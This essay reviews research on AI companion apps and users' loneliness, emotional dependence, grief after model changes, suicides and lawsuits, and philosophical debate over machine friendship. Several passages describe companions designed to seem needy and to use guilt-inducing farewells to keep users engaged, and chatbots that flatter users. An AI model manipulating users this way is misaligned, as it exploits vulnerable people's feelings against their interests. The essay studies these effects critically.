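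### What Character.AI users said and wrote

Folk and Dunn relied on what people remembered of the previous four months. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) combined a survey with chat histories. The team, mostly at Stanford University, surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, 237 of whom also donated chat histories, totalling 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages. Language models summarised the sessions and sorted them by purpose, and human checkers agreed with about 93 per cent of the classifications.

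People's stated reasons for using the app differed considerably from their behaviour. Only 11.8 per cent chose companionship as their main reason, but 51 per cent described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". The researchers found emotional and social support in 80 per cent of the donated sessions, and romantic or intimate role-play in 68 per cent.

Some of that support was probably fictional. In the supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), one example of "emotional and social support" is a user seeking advice from "a wise and experienced being" on carrying on a legacy and playing a part in an ongoing conflict. The user sounds more like a character in a fantasy story than a lonely person seeking comfort. People also chose which conversations to share, and those with lower well-being were more likely to share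 any.

This study measured well-being with six questions, answered on a 7-point scale, about loneliness, life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, support from others and belonging. People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower than others who used it equally intensively. The gap was 0.22 points in another model, which adjusted for the size of people's social networks instead of intensity of use. Part of the larger gap may therefore come from having few people to confide in.

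People with smaller networks had lower well-being, by about half a point for each standard deviation of network size. They also disclosed more to chatbots and were slightly more likely to want companionship from them, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation.

The link between disclosure and well-being depended on why people used the app. Each extra standard deviation of disclosure was associated with well-being 0.30 points lower among those who mainly wanted companionship, and 0.08 points higher among the others. Of the most revealing messages, 61 per cent were about emotional distress, 18 per cent about suicidal thoughts and 17.5 per cent about drugs or alcohol. Someone with suicidal thoughts is likely to have low well-being already, so disclosure could be linked to lower well-being even if confiding in the chatbot did no harm.

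Zhang and colleagues also report that the gap in well-being between companionship users and others was wider when use was more intensive. It is easy to read this as evidence that heavy companionship users fare worst. But among people with other motives, each standard deviation of intensity went with 0.30 points *more* well-being. Among companionship users, the figure was:

0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01 points

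So intensive companionship users had about the same well-being as light ones, and the gap between companionship users and other users widened with intensity because well-being was higher among the other intensive users. "Intensity" also partly measured enthusiasm, since the questions covered pride in using chatbots as well as time spent.

Only about 133 people named companionship as their main reason. When the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions of their chatbot, the differences by disclosure and intensity were not significant. When they used the chat histories, the difference by intensity was not significant. The overall link between companionship and lower well-being held on all three measures, but because the survey was done only once, it cannot rule out the explanation illustrated by the town.

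### From first use to companionship

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same team's second survey of Character.AI users, taken about a year after the first. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 took the second, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbot in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217 (52 to 66 per cent).

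People who used the app more intensively at first were using it more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers adjusted for whether they had originally started using it for companionship. They also disclosed more. The finding about companionship agrees with the survey of 404 regular users, some of whom had started out of curiosity and continued for emotional support.

The effects are small, despite the paper's subtitle, which says that sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being". After adjusting for well-being at the start, the researchers found no significant direct link between early intensity of use and well-being a year later (−0.03 standard deviations), and a further indirect link of −0.03 through continued use. Together, these imply that someone whose early use was one standard deviation heavier than average would later score about 0.06 standard deviations lower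 on well-being.

The evidence that chatbots displaced human contact is limited. Heavier users at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. But the researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen. A woman who started working from home, for example, might see fewer people and then chat more with a character to fill the day. Most participants did not return for the second survey, largely because they had left the website that recruited them, and those with lower well-being at the start were more likely to return. Statistical corrections help with such differences only if researchers have measured the relevant characteristics.

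Attachment can also form quickly with a new agent, at least in people who already have an AI companion. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 such people to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companion, but by the third week their views of the two had begun to converge. Their views of their own companion strongly predicted their views of the new chatbot.

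Much of a companion's apparent character may therefore come from the user's expectations and habits. By contrast, in the three-week study that Heyselaar cites, people liked a chatbot less with every conversation. The quality of the chatbots may explain the difference, or people who already have a companion may be the ones whose interest didn't fade. To find out, researchers would have to follow a large group from their first conversation, including everyone who gives up after a week.

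*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026), by a Finnish-led team, uses social media posts to look for changes around the time people started using companions. It is a quasi-experiment, which approximates a trial without random assignment, and according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, it covered two years. Users came to write more about other people and expressed more grief, but also used more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

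This could mean that companions deepened users' distress, that users had got used to confiding in a chatbot and so wrote more openly elsewhere, or that they had started using it as their lives got worse. The team also interviewed 18 people, who described relationships with the companion that developed like human ones, from a first approach through growing closeness to a bond. Some had used the companion to rehearse social situations, while others described relying on it too much and withdrawing from people.

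### Do companions help the connected and harm the isolated?

In "How AI companions could deepen social inequality" (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026), Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan base their argument on those two uses. According to the summary in SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), people with strong families and friendships tend to use a companion to supplement those relationships, for instance to practise a difficult conversation or to calm down until a friend is free. Isolated people are more likely to use one as a replacement. They then get less practice with real people and lose some of their social skills, which makes human company harder to find. This widens the gap between the two groups, and weak regulation leaves the isolated group exposed.

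The paper offers this as a framework for existing evidence and does not claim to have settled cause and effect. The idea has a precedent in research on internet use. In 2002 the psychologist Robert Kraut, who later co-wrote both Stanford studies of Character.AI, found that using the internet predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with little. He and his colleagues called this pattern "rich get richer". SmarterArticles points out that lonely people in 1990s chat rooms, unlike those using chatbots, were talking to other people.

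An experiment by Dunn and her colleagues supports the first part of the argument. They asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with AI were more likely to have the conversation than those who talked to AI about something else. Only people who have somebody to talk to can benefit in this way.

There is also evidence that isolated people are more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, both in Folk and Dunn's surveys and among Character.AI users. But there is little evidence so far that this use harms them more than it harms other people. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the link between companionship use and well-being depended on the size of people's social networks, and found no meaningful difference. The data fitted a model without such a difference about 6.5 times better than a model with one.

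When they looked at intensity instead of companionship, they did find a difference. The table uses their published estimates to show the expected well-being of four kinds of user, in points above or below a user with average intensity and an average network. "Small", "large", "light" and "intensive" mean one standard deviation from the average:

| | Light use | Intensive use |
|---|---|---|
| Small social network | −0.87 | −0.15 |
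| Large social network | +0.37 | +0.65 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that having a large network went with a smaller advantage in well-being among intensive users (0.80 points) than among light users (1.24 points), and suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefit of having friends. But in the same data, intensive users had higher well-being than light users, and the gap was larger among people with small networks (0.72 points) than among people with large ones (0.28 points). If anything, that is the opposite of "rich get richer". Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) nevertheless says that intense use among people with smaller networks went with poor well-being. Their well-being was below average, but light users with small networks scored much lower. These differences don't show that intensive use helped anyone, since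 happier people may simply be more enthusiastic users.

In short studies, too, lonely and isolated people seem to gain the most. Lonelier participants reported more relief in De Freitas's experiments, and older people in Japan with little human contact improved most after four weeks with a robot. The Guangzhou survey suggests the same pattern, though it collected data only once. SmarterArticles describes a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90 per cent of whom were lonely. Thirty said, without being asked, that the app had stopped them thinking about suicide.

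These results are weaker than they seem, because people who start out very lonely often improve anyway. They also don't directly contradict the Singapore researchers, because a lonely person might get more relief from each conversation and therefore make less effort to see people over the following year. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

Companions could also widen the gap without harming isolated people any more than others, simply because isolated people use them more. The Character.AI figures give a rough idea of how much this might matter. A user with a small network is about 6 percentage points more likely to use the app mainly for companionship than a user with a large one. Suppose that such use really lowers well-being by 0.22 points, so that none of the link comes from unhappy people seeking company. It would then add this much to the gap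 between the two groups:

0.06 × 0.22 ≈ 0.013 points

The gap in well-being between people with small and large networks is about 1 point, so companionship use would explain roughly 1 per cent of it. With the larger estimate of 0.48 points, it would explain about 3 per cent.

This calculation leaves out the most worrying possibility, that companions gradually shrink people's networks. The closest available test is Folk and Dunn's broader measure, and more chatbot use did not significantly predict less social connection. However, a year may be too short for anyone to lose social skills, and an average over all users could hide losses among the most isolated.

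A proper test would randomly assign both isolated and well-connected people to use a companion or do without one for several months, and record how much time they spent with others before and after. The trial that took AI away barely detected an overall effect of 0.10 standard deviations with 625 people. Detecting a difference of that size between the effects on isolated and well-connected people would take about 2,500, because comparing effects between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as measuring an overall effect of the same size.

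## Emotional dependence: users' accounts and the dispute over its definition

Average loneliness scores would hardly change if one user in a hundred became so dependent on an agent that it damaged their life. Some users say this has happened to them. Karen Shen, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues studied such accounts. They think the design of chatbots could contribute to the problem, according to UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026). Users described problems including failed attempts to quit, distress when they couldn't reach the program, and constant thoughts about the chatbot, according to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*. The most common pattern was deep immersion in fictional worlds, which some users preferred to their actual lives.

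Other users describe a bond they are glad to have. In research covered by The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies*, a 37-year-old woman said that her Replika, unlike her former partners, made her feel "valuable and wanted". She might answer some questions about addiction the same way as a person who can't stop using a chatbot.

### From frequent use to addiction

Researchers often use "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" loosely. The table distinguishes six terms with the example of Pete, an invented long-haul driver who talks to an agent on his phone.

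| Term | Meaning | Pete |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | Talking to an agent often | Chats for an hour every working day |
| Fondness | Liking the agent | Looks forward to its jokes |
| Attachment | A lasting bond with one particular figure, who provides security | Wants this agent, and no other, after a bad day |
| Emotional dependence | Needing an agent to regulate one's feelings, so that losing access causes distress | Can't calm down by any other means when the app is offline |
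| Problematic use | Use that a person struggles to control and that harms other parts of life | Talks until three in the morning and keeps missing early deliveries |
| Addiction | A clinical disorder, with lasting loss of control and serious harm | Has lost his job over it, has tried to stop and can't |

Attachment has the most technical meaning. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) lists four functions of an attachment bond: people want to stay close to the attachment figure, turn to it when distressed (a "safe haven"), draw enough confidence from it to explore the world (a "secure base"), and feel distress when separated from it.

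None of these conditions has to lead to the next. Most people are attached to a partner or a parent, and nobody calls that a disorder. Hours of use aren't enough to identify dependence either, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, two people may use an agent equally often, one for casual enjoyment and the other as a main way of managing their emotions.

### Affection as a symptom

Questionnaires blur these distinctions. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, measured problematic use with ten statements, most of them from an existing scale for ChatGPT. People rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the average. Some statements describe clear harm, such as "I have lost interest in previously enjoyable activities" because of AI, or losing sleep through excessive use. Others are more ambiguous:

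- "I constantly have thoughts related to AI conversational agents lingering in my mind."
- "I progressively spend more time with AI conversational agents."
- "I become fully absorbed when using AI conversational agents."
- "I turn to AI conversational agents to alleviate feelings of helplessness or anxiety."

If the statements were about a new boyfriend, a happy woman might agree with all four. Suppose a contented Replika user strongly agrees with these four and strongly disagrees with the six others. Her score is:

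(4 × 5 + 6 × 1) ÷ 10 = 2.6

In Suh and colleagues' sample of 114 adults, a score of 2.6 was at about the 90th percentile. A user could score that high, and so rank among the most problematic users, without reporting any lost sleep, neglected work or abandoned hobby. Even the statement about hiding one's use from family, friends or therapists is hard to interpret, because many Americans disapprove of using chatbots for loneliness and a user may only want to avoid an argument.

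*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out that some scales may also mix emotional dependence with functional dependence, or practical reliance. Researchers developed these scales themselves for chatbots, basing them on symptoms of addiction such as craving and withdrawal. A programmer who can't finish her work when ChatGPT is offline will be upset, but she may not miss its company. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another review, describes research in which users felt "incomplete" without access to AI, which could reflect either kind of dependence.

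Researchers can reduce the problem by reporting the parts of a scale separately. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes the AI Attachment Scale, a set of 15 statements that its developers tested on 1,259 people. The scale has separate parts for emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral consideration for the AI. Only the second directly concerns displacement. A user who is fond of an agent and thinks people should treat it with respect could get a high total even if the agent hasn't replaced human contact.

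A high score on dependence or problematic use may mean that a user is in trouble or just that they like their chatbot, so the individual answers need checking. This includes the high scores of heavier users in the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI.

### Motives and problematic use a year later

Suh and colleagues wanted to know whether people's reasons for using AI predict later problems. Their participants had taken part in a five-week experiment in the summer of 2024. At the end of it they rated four kinds of motive, and in August 2025 they answered the ten statements about problematic use. The table shows how much higher people scored on the 1-to-5 scale for each standard deviation of a motive, after adjustment for age, education and mental health:

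| Motive in 2024 | Difference in problematic use in 2025 | Share that emotional use could account for |
|---|---|---|
| Social (relieving loneliness, having something to interact with) | 0.33 points | 77% |
| Escape (avoiding stress or responsibility) | 0.31 points | 52% |
| Entertainment | 0.29 points | 57% |
| Instrumental (finding information, learning) | 0.20 points | 94% |

Problematic use had a standard deviation of 0.68 points, so the link with social motives is fairly strong:

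0.328 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 0.48 standard deviations

People with any social motive scored about half a point higher than people with none. But the four motives overlap, and the study was too small to show that one predicts problems better than another, so it doesn't establish that looking for company is riskier than looking for fun.

The last column comes from a mediation analysis. In 2025, participants also said whether they used AI "to manage my feelings" and "to overcome certain difficulties", and the researchers averaged the two answers to measure emotional use. Emotional use could account for most of the link between each motive and later problems, while how often people used AI could account for only 17 to 39 per cent of it.

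This suggests that designers who want to spot problematic use should look at what people use an agent for, not just how long they use it. It's weaker evidence that emotional use *causes* problematic use. The researchers measured both in the same survey, and using AI to manage one's feelings is close to one of the ten "symptoms". The result held when they dropped that symptom, and also when they used either question about emotional use alone. The second check matters because "certain difficulties" could include practical problems, such as a broken spreadsheet. However, nobody had measured problematic use in 2024, so some participants may already have had it when they rated their motives.

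The 2024 experiment was a more direct test. For five weeks, researchers had some participants talk to an AI for at least ten minutes a day about personal struggles, stress and similar matters, while others carried on as usual. A year later, the first group averaged 1.68 for problematic use and the second 1.52. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are consistent with anything from a small benefit to a harm of about 0.4 points. The assigned emotional use evidently didn't create widespread problems, though people who choose to use AI this way may respond differently.

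Loneliness in 2024 had almost no correlation with problematic use in 2025 (0.03), while loneliness in 2025 had a correlation of 0.29. With 114 people, the study could have missed a modest link. It also lost many of the people most likely to develop problems, since those who didn't return were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have had a mental health condition. Only seven of the remaining participants scored above the midpoint of the scale, and none averaged 4 or more. The results therefore describe differences among people who mostly had no serious problem.

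Anxiety about relationships may be a better warning sign than loneliness. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* reports that Shupeng Heng and Ziwan Zhang found more problematic use among people who worry about rejection. The link was stronger among people who tended to see AI as human. This fits Bartz's finding that anxious attachment predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did, but it is again a correlation.

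### Attachment, addiction or neither

In a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues checked 12 studies of robots and chatbots against strict psychological definitions. They concluded, Dolan reports, that people form bonds that matter to them, but that the studies don't demonstrate true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They describe a wide range of involvement, with no single path from warm feelings to a disorder.

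The review provides only limited support for a general conclusion. The records of the original literature search had not survived, so the team rebuilt its list of studies and doesn't claim the list is complete. Two of the 12 studies were preprints. The 12 studies didn't prove that attachment or addiction occurs, but they don't rule out either one.

De Freitas argues that users of companion apps already show all four signs of attachment. In an interview study of 14 Replika users, people talked to the app daily, and some kept it open while they worked, which looks like a wish to stay close. Users turn to their companions for comfort, and many are distressed when an update changes their companion. He also cites a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion felt more connected to their university than students without one, which might be a sign that the companion served as a secure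 base. He considers this last sign the least well supported.

He goes further and calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they reply, seem to understand, never judge and are always available. His evidence only partly supports the word "hyper". In a survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, and expected to mourn it more than any other technology, though they expected to mourn a pet even more. ChatGPT users felt less close to ChatGPT than to any of the people they rated, including strangers.

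De Freitas's more original claim concerns caregiving. People want to comfort someone who appears to need them, and a companion can be designed to appear needy. If it responds to a goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember?", leaving feels like abandoning somebody. Some users do seem to feel this responsibility. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes research in which Replika users felt that it had needs and emotions they must attend to. If De Freitas is right, an agent could displace human contact even when it gives little comfort, because the user is busy looking after it.

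De Freitas and Impram's team disagree less than they seem to. De Freitas doesn't argue that users are addicted, and Impram's team doesn't deny that the bonds are important. Part of the dispute is over words. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines such attachment as a "one-way, non-reciprocal" bond, while De Freitas lists reciprocity among the features that make companions special. The same conversation can fit both descriptions, because De Freitas uses reciprocity to mean that companions respond to what the user says.

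The remaining disagreements are about facts, and experiments could help settle them. To test for attachment, researchers could give regular users a stressful task, such as preparing a speech, and then randomly assign them to talk to their own companion, to an equally capable but unfamiliar agent, or to nobody. If only their own companion calmed them, that would be good evidence that it serves as a safe haven. If the unfamiliar agent worked just as well, users would seem to need a service more than a particular figure. Hwang and colleagues found that within three weeks people came to see a new chatbot much as they saw their own companion, which hints at the second result.

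To show that users are addicted, researchers would have to follow heavy users over time. Clinicians would need to assess these users, rather than rely on questionnaires alone, and find that they kept trying to stop, failed, and continued despite serious harm. They would also have to rule out that the users were coping with another problem. If heavy use disappeared once a user's depression lifted, it would be hard to call it a separate disorder. De Freitas proposes testing his own theory by increasing some users' attachment, for example through personalisation, and then checking whether guilt-inducing farewells keep those users talking for longer.

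*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that participants in such experiments may grieve if they lose a companion when the study ends.

### When a companion changes or disappears

In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Adult subscribers in other countries lost it too. According to *AI Gossip* (2025), the company restored some of it for paying users after an outcry. In 2025 Italy fined Luka 5 million euros.

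In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many users found warm, with GPT-5, which reportedly seemed colder and flattered them less. OpenAI gave paying users access to GPT-4o again within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That could still be several hundred thousand people.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by De Freitas and his colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each of the first two changes. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent for Replika and from 20 to 33 per cent for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20 per cent for Replika and 15 per cent for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

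These percentages count only posts that expressed such a loss. *Alignment Is Not Enough* cites an earlier analysis of the Replika change, which found that posts about mental health rose from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of the total. That is a fivefold increase, but still fewer than one post in 100. People who post on a Replika forum are also probably more attached than the average user, and their posts can't establish a diagnosis.

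Some of the reaction may have been ordinary annoyance at losing something people had paid for. De Freitas and his colleagues tried to separate this annoyance from grief by asking Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. Users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, car or voice assistant, but didn't expect to be much more disappointed. This suggests that they would experience it as losing a relationship, although people often predict their feelings badly.

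When an app called Soulmate closed in 2023, a user whom Scientific American calls Mike lost Anne, a companion he had created. "I hope she can come back," he told Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University.

Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, reviewed 14 studies of the alteration or loss of conversational agents. Users described separation distress, symptoms of depression and isolation, often in the language of death. The review can't show how common these reactions are, because it included only studies of dependence or grief and would have excluded a study of users who switched to another app without distress.

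Grief shows that the companion mattered, but it isn't enough by itself to show emotional dependence, because people also grieve for friends and dogs they never relied on to stay calm. To show dependence, researchers would need to know whether users could still calm themselves in other ways, whether they went on working and seeing people, and how long the distress lasted. They can't learn this from a month of Reddit posts. Looking for grief can also miss dependence, since someone who depends heavily on an agent will show no grief as long as it works.

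*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares users' reactions to Replika's change to withdrawal from an addictive behaviour. What users do next could help distinguish withdrawal from grief, because a person who craves a type of experience should accept a substitute, while a mourner wants one particular companion back. Two responses that Alcívar Ponce and colleagues describe look more like grief. Some users exported their conversations and tried to rebuild the same companion on another platform, and others avoided chatbots altogether.

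### Deaths and lawsuits

Several families have sued companies over deaths that followed long conversations with chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had talked to the app's characters for months, died by suicide. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so her case will not produce a verdict on what caused his death. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California who had confided in ChatGPT sued OpenAI over his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply to the court.

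Such cases can show how an agent failed, particularly when the family has the full conversation. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, covers a paper that links extensive use to "severe negative outcomes", including suicide. But a list of deaths can't show how often chatbots cause them, because that would require knowing how many people use chatbots and how many would have died anyway.

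Both are large. Pew's poll implies that about 10 million American adults have used chatbots for companionship. In the United States, about 14 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If companionship users died at that rate and chatbots had no effect, the number of deaths among them would be:

10,000,000 × 14 ÷ 100,000 = 1,400 a year

Many of these people would leave behind distressing conversations with a chatbot. If chatbots prevented a tenth of the deaths, there would still be 1,260, and if they caused a tenth more, there would be 1,540. A journalist who found 20 such cases could not tell from them whether chatbots had reduced or increased the number of deaths. Lonely people already have a higher risk of suicide, so a fair comparison would need non-users who were equally lonely.

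### Users who report lasting benefit

Some heavy users say a companion has improved their lives. The "fulfilled dependent" users in Liu and colleagues' survey, for example, thought their chatbot helped them deal with people. De Freitas told Boles that "attachment to an AI is not problematic per se", and that a sense of security and support can make someone more resilient. He worries more that a company can take the support away.

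In the 2024 survey of student Replika users by Bethanie Maples and her colleagues, 90 per cent of the students felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot, as Dolan notes. Thirty students, 3 per cent of the sample, credited Replika with stopping them from killing themselves.

Nobody asked every student about this directly, so others may have felt the same and not mentioned it. If the 30 reports are accurate, they are also a reason to be careful about sudden product changes, because a user who credits an app with keeping them alive may be in danger when it changes.

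The survey can't show that Replika saved 30 lives. Without the app, some of these students would have survived anyway, since many people who think about suicide never attempt it, and they might have called a friend or a crisis line instead. The study had no comparison group. It also surveyed only current users, so it missed anyone who had died and students who had quit because the app didn't help. The students used a version of Replika from before ChatGPT's release, so their answers are weak evidence of how safely a current agent would respond in a crisis.

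Researchers could run a trial in which people with suicidal thoughts all receive ordinary care, with crisis staff on call, and half are also offered a companion chatbot. Because suicide attempts are rare, the trial would probably need thousands of participants to show whether the chatbot prevented any.

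## Arguments about whether a machine can be good company

Some philosophers would object to companion apps even if a large trial showed that they are safe and keep people less lonely for years, because they think the companionship itself is flawed. They argue that an agent cannot care about its user, and that any comfort it gives rests on a false belief. Other critics argue that companion apps make people worse at human relationships, or that they relieve loneliness that people need to feel. How much these objections matter depends on both the facts and what makes a person's life go well.

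### Whether friends must care about each other

Aristotle used wine to explain what friendship requires. People love wine, but *Book 8* of his *Nicomachean Ethics* calls it ridiculous to wish wine well, except in the sense of hoping it will keep until one drinks it. Friends wish each other well for the other's sake. Aristotle adds that each must know that the other does. Applied to conversational agents, the argument is:

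1. Two parties are friends only if each wishes the other well for the other's own sake, and both know it.
2. A conversational agent does not wish anybody well.
3. Therefore, nobody is friends with a conversational agent.

The philosopher John Danaher set out a modern version of the argument that robots cannot be true friends in a 2017 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, to answer it. The argument starts from the kind of friendship Aristotle valued most, in which people share values and make each other better. Such friends have interests in common, are honest about who they are, treat each other as equals and meet in many different situations. Critics say that robots fail on every count because they have no inner life to share, their makers give them a tone of voice that wrongly suggests they care, they are too alien to be equals, and they can do only a few things.

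The last complaint is weaker now that an agent can discuss subjects as different as a divorce and the Qing dynasty, though it still can't help with physical tasks such as moving furniture.

Danaher's boldest reply is that we can't look inside a human friend's mind either. We judge whether a friend cares about us by their behaviour, so we would have the same grounds for calling a robot a friend if it behaved the same way. His later article, *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), argues that robots can plausibly be friends even in Aristotle's highest sense. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* criticises defences of this kind for relying on behaviour when the dispute is about inner features.

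That criticism seems right. Suppose a woman pretends for forty years to love her husband because he is rich. He has excellent evidence that she loves him, but she doesn't, and he would be horrified to find out. Her behaviour mattered to him largely as a sign of her feelings. Kind words are also weaker evidence of feeling when they come from a language model. People who talk kindly often feel something, but a model trained on their words could produce the same ones whether or not it cared.

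Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, argue that friends don't need to have particular feelings. They imagine Shelly and Sam, who both want their friend Charlie to succeed. When Charlie does, the excitable Shelly is overjoyed, while Sam, who is depressed, feels much less. Yet Sam may want Charlie's success just as much and be just as good a friend. They conclude that feelings are only a sign of what matters, which is that both sides have good intentions and mostly find the relationship rewarding. On this view, people can already be friends with AI.

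This moves the disagreement from feelings to intentions. *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship* (Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI) also denies that AI can have good intentions. It adds that an AI that could have them would be our slave, which is a poor basis for friendship. *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good* (Munn and Weijers, 2025) rejects the objection that friendship requires equality. Inequality alone does seem compatible with friendship, since a grandmother and a small child can be close. But a person can own an AI and switch it off, which neither the grandmother nor the child can do to the other.

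Danaher's more modest reply is stronger. He points out that many human ties also fall short of the ideal and are still worth having. Matches with his regular tennis partner would be just as enjoyable if the partner were lying about his own job and family. People can value one-way ties too. Soldiers in Iraq gave a bomb-disposal robot called Boomer a funeral with a 21-gun salute, because they felt it had saved their lives many times.

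Danaher calls such ties friendships of pleasure or utility. Aristotle would probably refuse to call them friendships, because an agent, like wine, can give pleasure but has no goodwill toward the person enjoying it. But this is mostly a dispute about the word "friendship". People enjoy a familiar voice on the radio without supposing that the presenter is devoted to them. The reciprocity argument is a good reason not to call an agent a friend, but to show that an agent is bad company, a critic also has to show that it misleads people or keeps them from their friends.

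### Comfort that rests on a false belief

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that artificial companions do mislead people. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, discusses AIBO, a robot dog that Sony advertised as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". With Linda Sparrow, a consultant on care for older people, he later extended the argument to robot carers. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, distinguish between being happier and being better off. Together, the two papers argue roughly as follows:

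1. People gain much from a robot's companionship only if they believe, perhaps unconsciously, that it cares about them.
2. This belief is false.
3. People want others to care about them, and merely believing that somebody cares does not make them better off.
4. Therefore, a robot's companionship does not make people much better off, even if it makes them happier.

Sparrow also thinks we have a weak duty to ourselves to see the world accurately. To support the third premise, he adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In his version, bedridden grandparents in a drab nursing home are connected to a machine that convinces them they are going to parties, ballroom dances and ski slopes, and they are overjoyed. Sparrow expects few people to find this acceptable, even if the grandparents learn the truth and choose to stay connected.

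This case is disturbing partly because the machine replaces the grandparents' whole lives. If they knew that the skiing was simulated, did it for an hour a day and still saw their grandchildren, the machine would seem more like a thoughtful present. Using an agent for an hour in the evening is closer to that.

The main weakness is the first premise, because many people know that they are talking to a machine and value the conversation anyway. In *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem* (2025), the psychologist Paul Bloom describes opening ChatGPT after three in the morning during a long bout of insomnia. He didn't believe it was conscious and felt faintly ridiculous, but he found the conversation "unexpectedly calming". Even Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist and prominent critic of artificial companions, has found that many people are fairly satisfied with pretend empathy, according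 to the Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024).

Sparrow anticipated this reply. He says that we could love a robot as we love a pet only if we believed that it loved us back, so people who know it doesn't and love it anyway must subconsciously believe that it does. That is hard to test, and a simpler explanation is that people can have feelings for things they know aren't real, as when they cry at a film without believing that the actor has died. Rodogno, in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, also rejects the charge that attachment to robot pets is sentimental. Hornsby, in a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, separates users who are deluded from those who play an "imaginative game of friendship". She argues that neither kind of relationship is inherently bad and that both may have real value for some people, though less than human friendship.

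Sparrow and Sparrow give a better answer in a footnote. They accept that people who aren't deceived might enjoy a robot, but they compare this to enjoying an interesting view from a window and doubt that it would do much lasting good. Most of the chatbot trials that lasted weeks found no lasting drop in loneliness, which partly supports their doubt. But the enjoyment is still worth having, particularly for someone who can't go out.

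The argument is strongest for people who really are mistaken, such as a woman with dementia who thinks the voice on her table is her sister. It may also apply to users who know the truth at first but gradually become less clear about it. Turkle blames the way the agents speak. In *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*, an interview with Laine Perfas (2026), she calls the use of "I" the "original sin of chatbots" because it suggests that somebody is there. Sparrow concedes that his argument would no longer apply if a robot had a real personality.

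### Lost skills and lower standards

Turkle's best-known argument is about what happens to people who get used to such company. They tell her that a chatbot takes the stress out of relationships, because there is no friction or second-guessing and no fear that it will leave them, as the Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn’t actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023) reports. She thinks that this makes them less willing to be vulnerable with other people. Her argument can be put like this:

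1. Getting along with people takes skills, such as apologising and putting up with disagreement, and people keep these skills by using them.
2. An agent demands nothing of its user, so talking to it gives no practice.
3. People who are used to an agent come to judge other people by its standards.
4. Therefore, people who rely on agents for company become worse at human relationships and less willing to have them.

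All of this is empirical. The only value judgement is the unstated one that demanding human relationships are worth more than easy artificial ones.

The third premise has the best support. In *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, Turkle told Hayes (2026), "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver." The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found something similar. An agreeable chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives than a neutral one did.

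The second premise is too strong as a claim about machine relationships in general, which is how Turkle applies it in her 2026 book *Artificial Intimacy*. In the experiment by Dunn and her colleagues, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to go through with it. Bloom notes that users can also ask an agent to flatter them less and disagree with them more.

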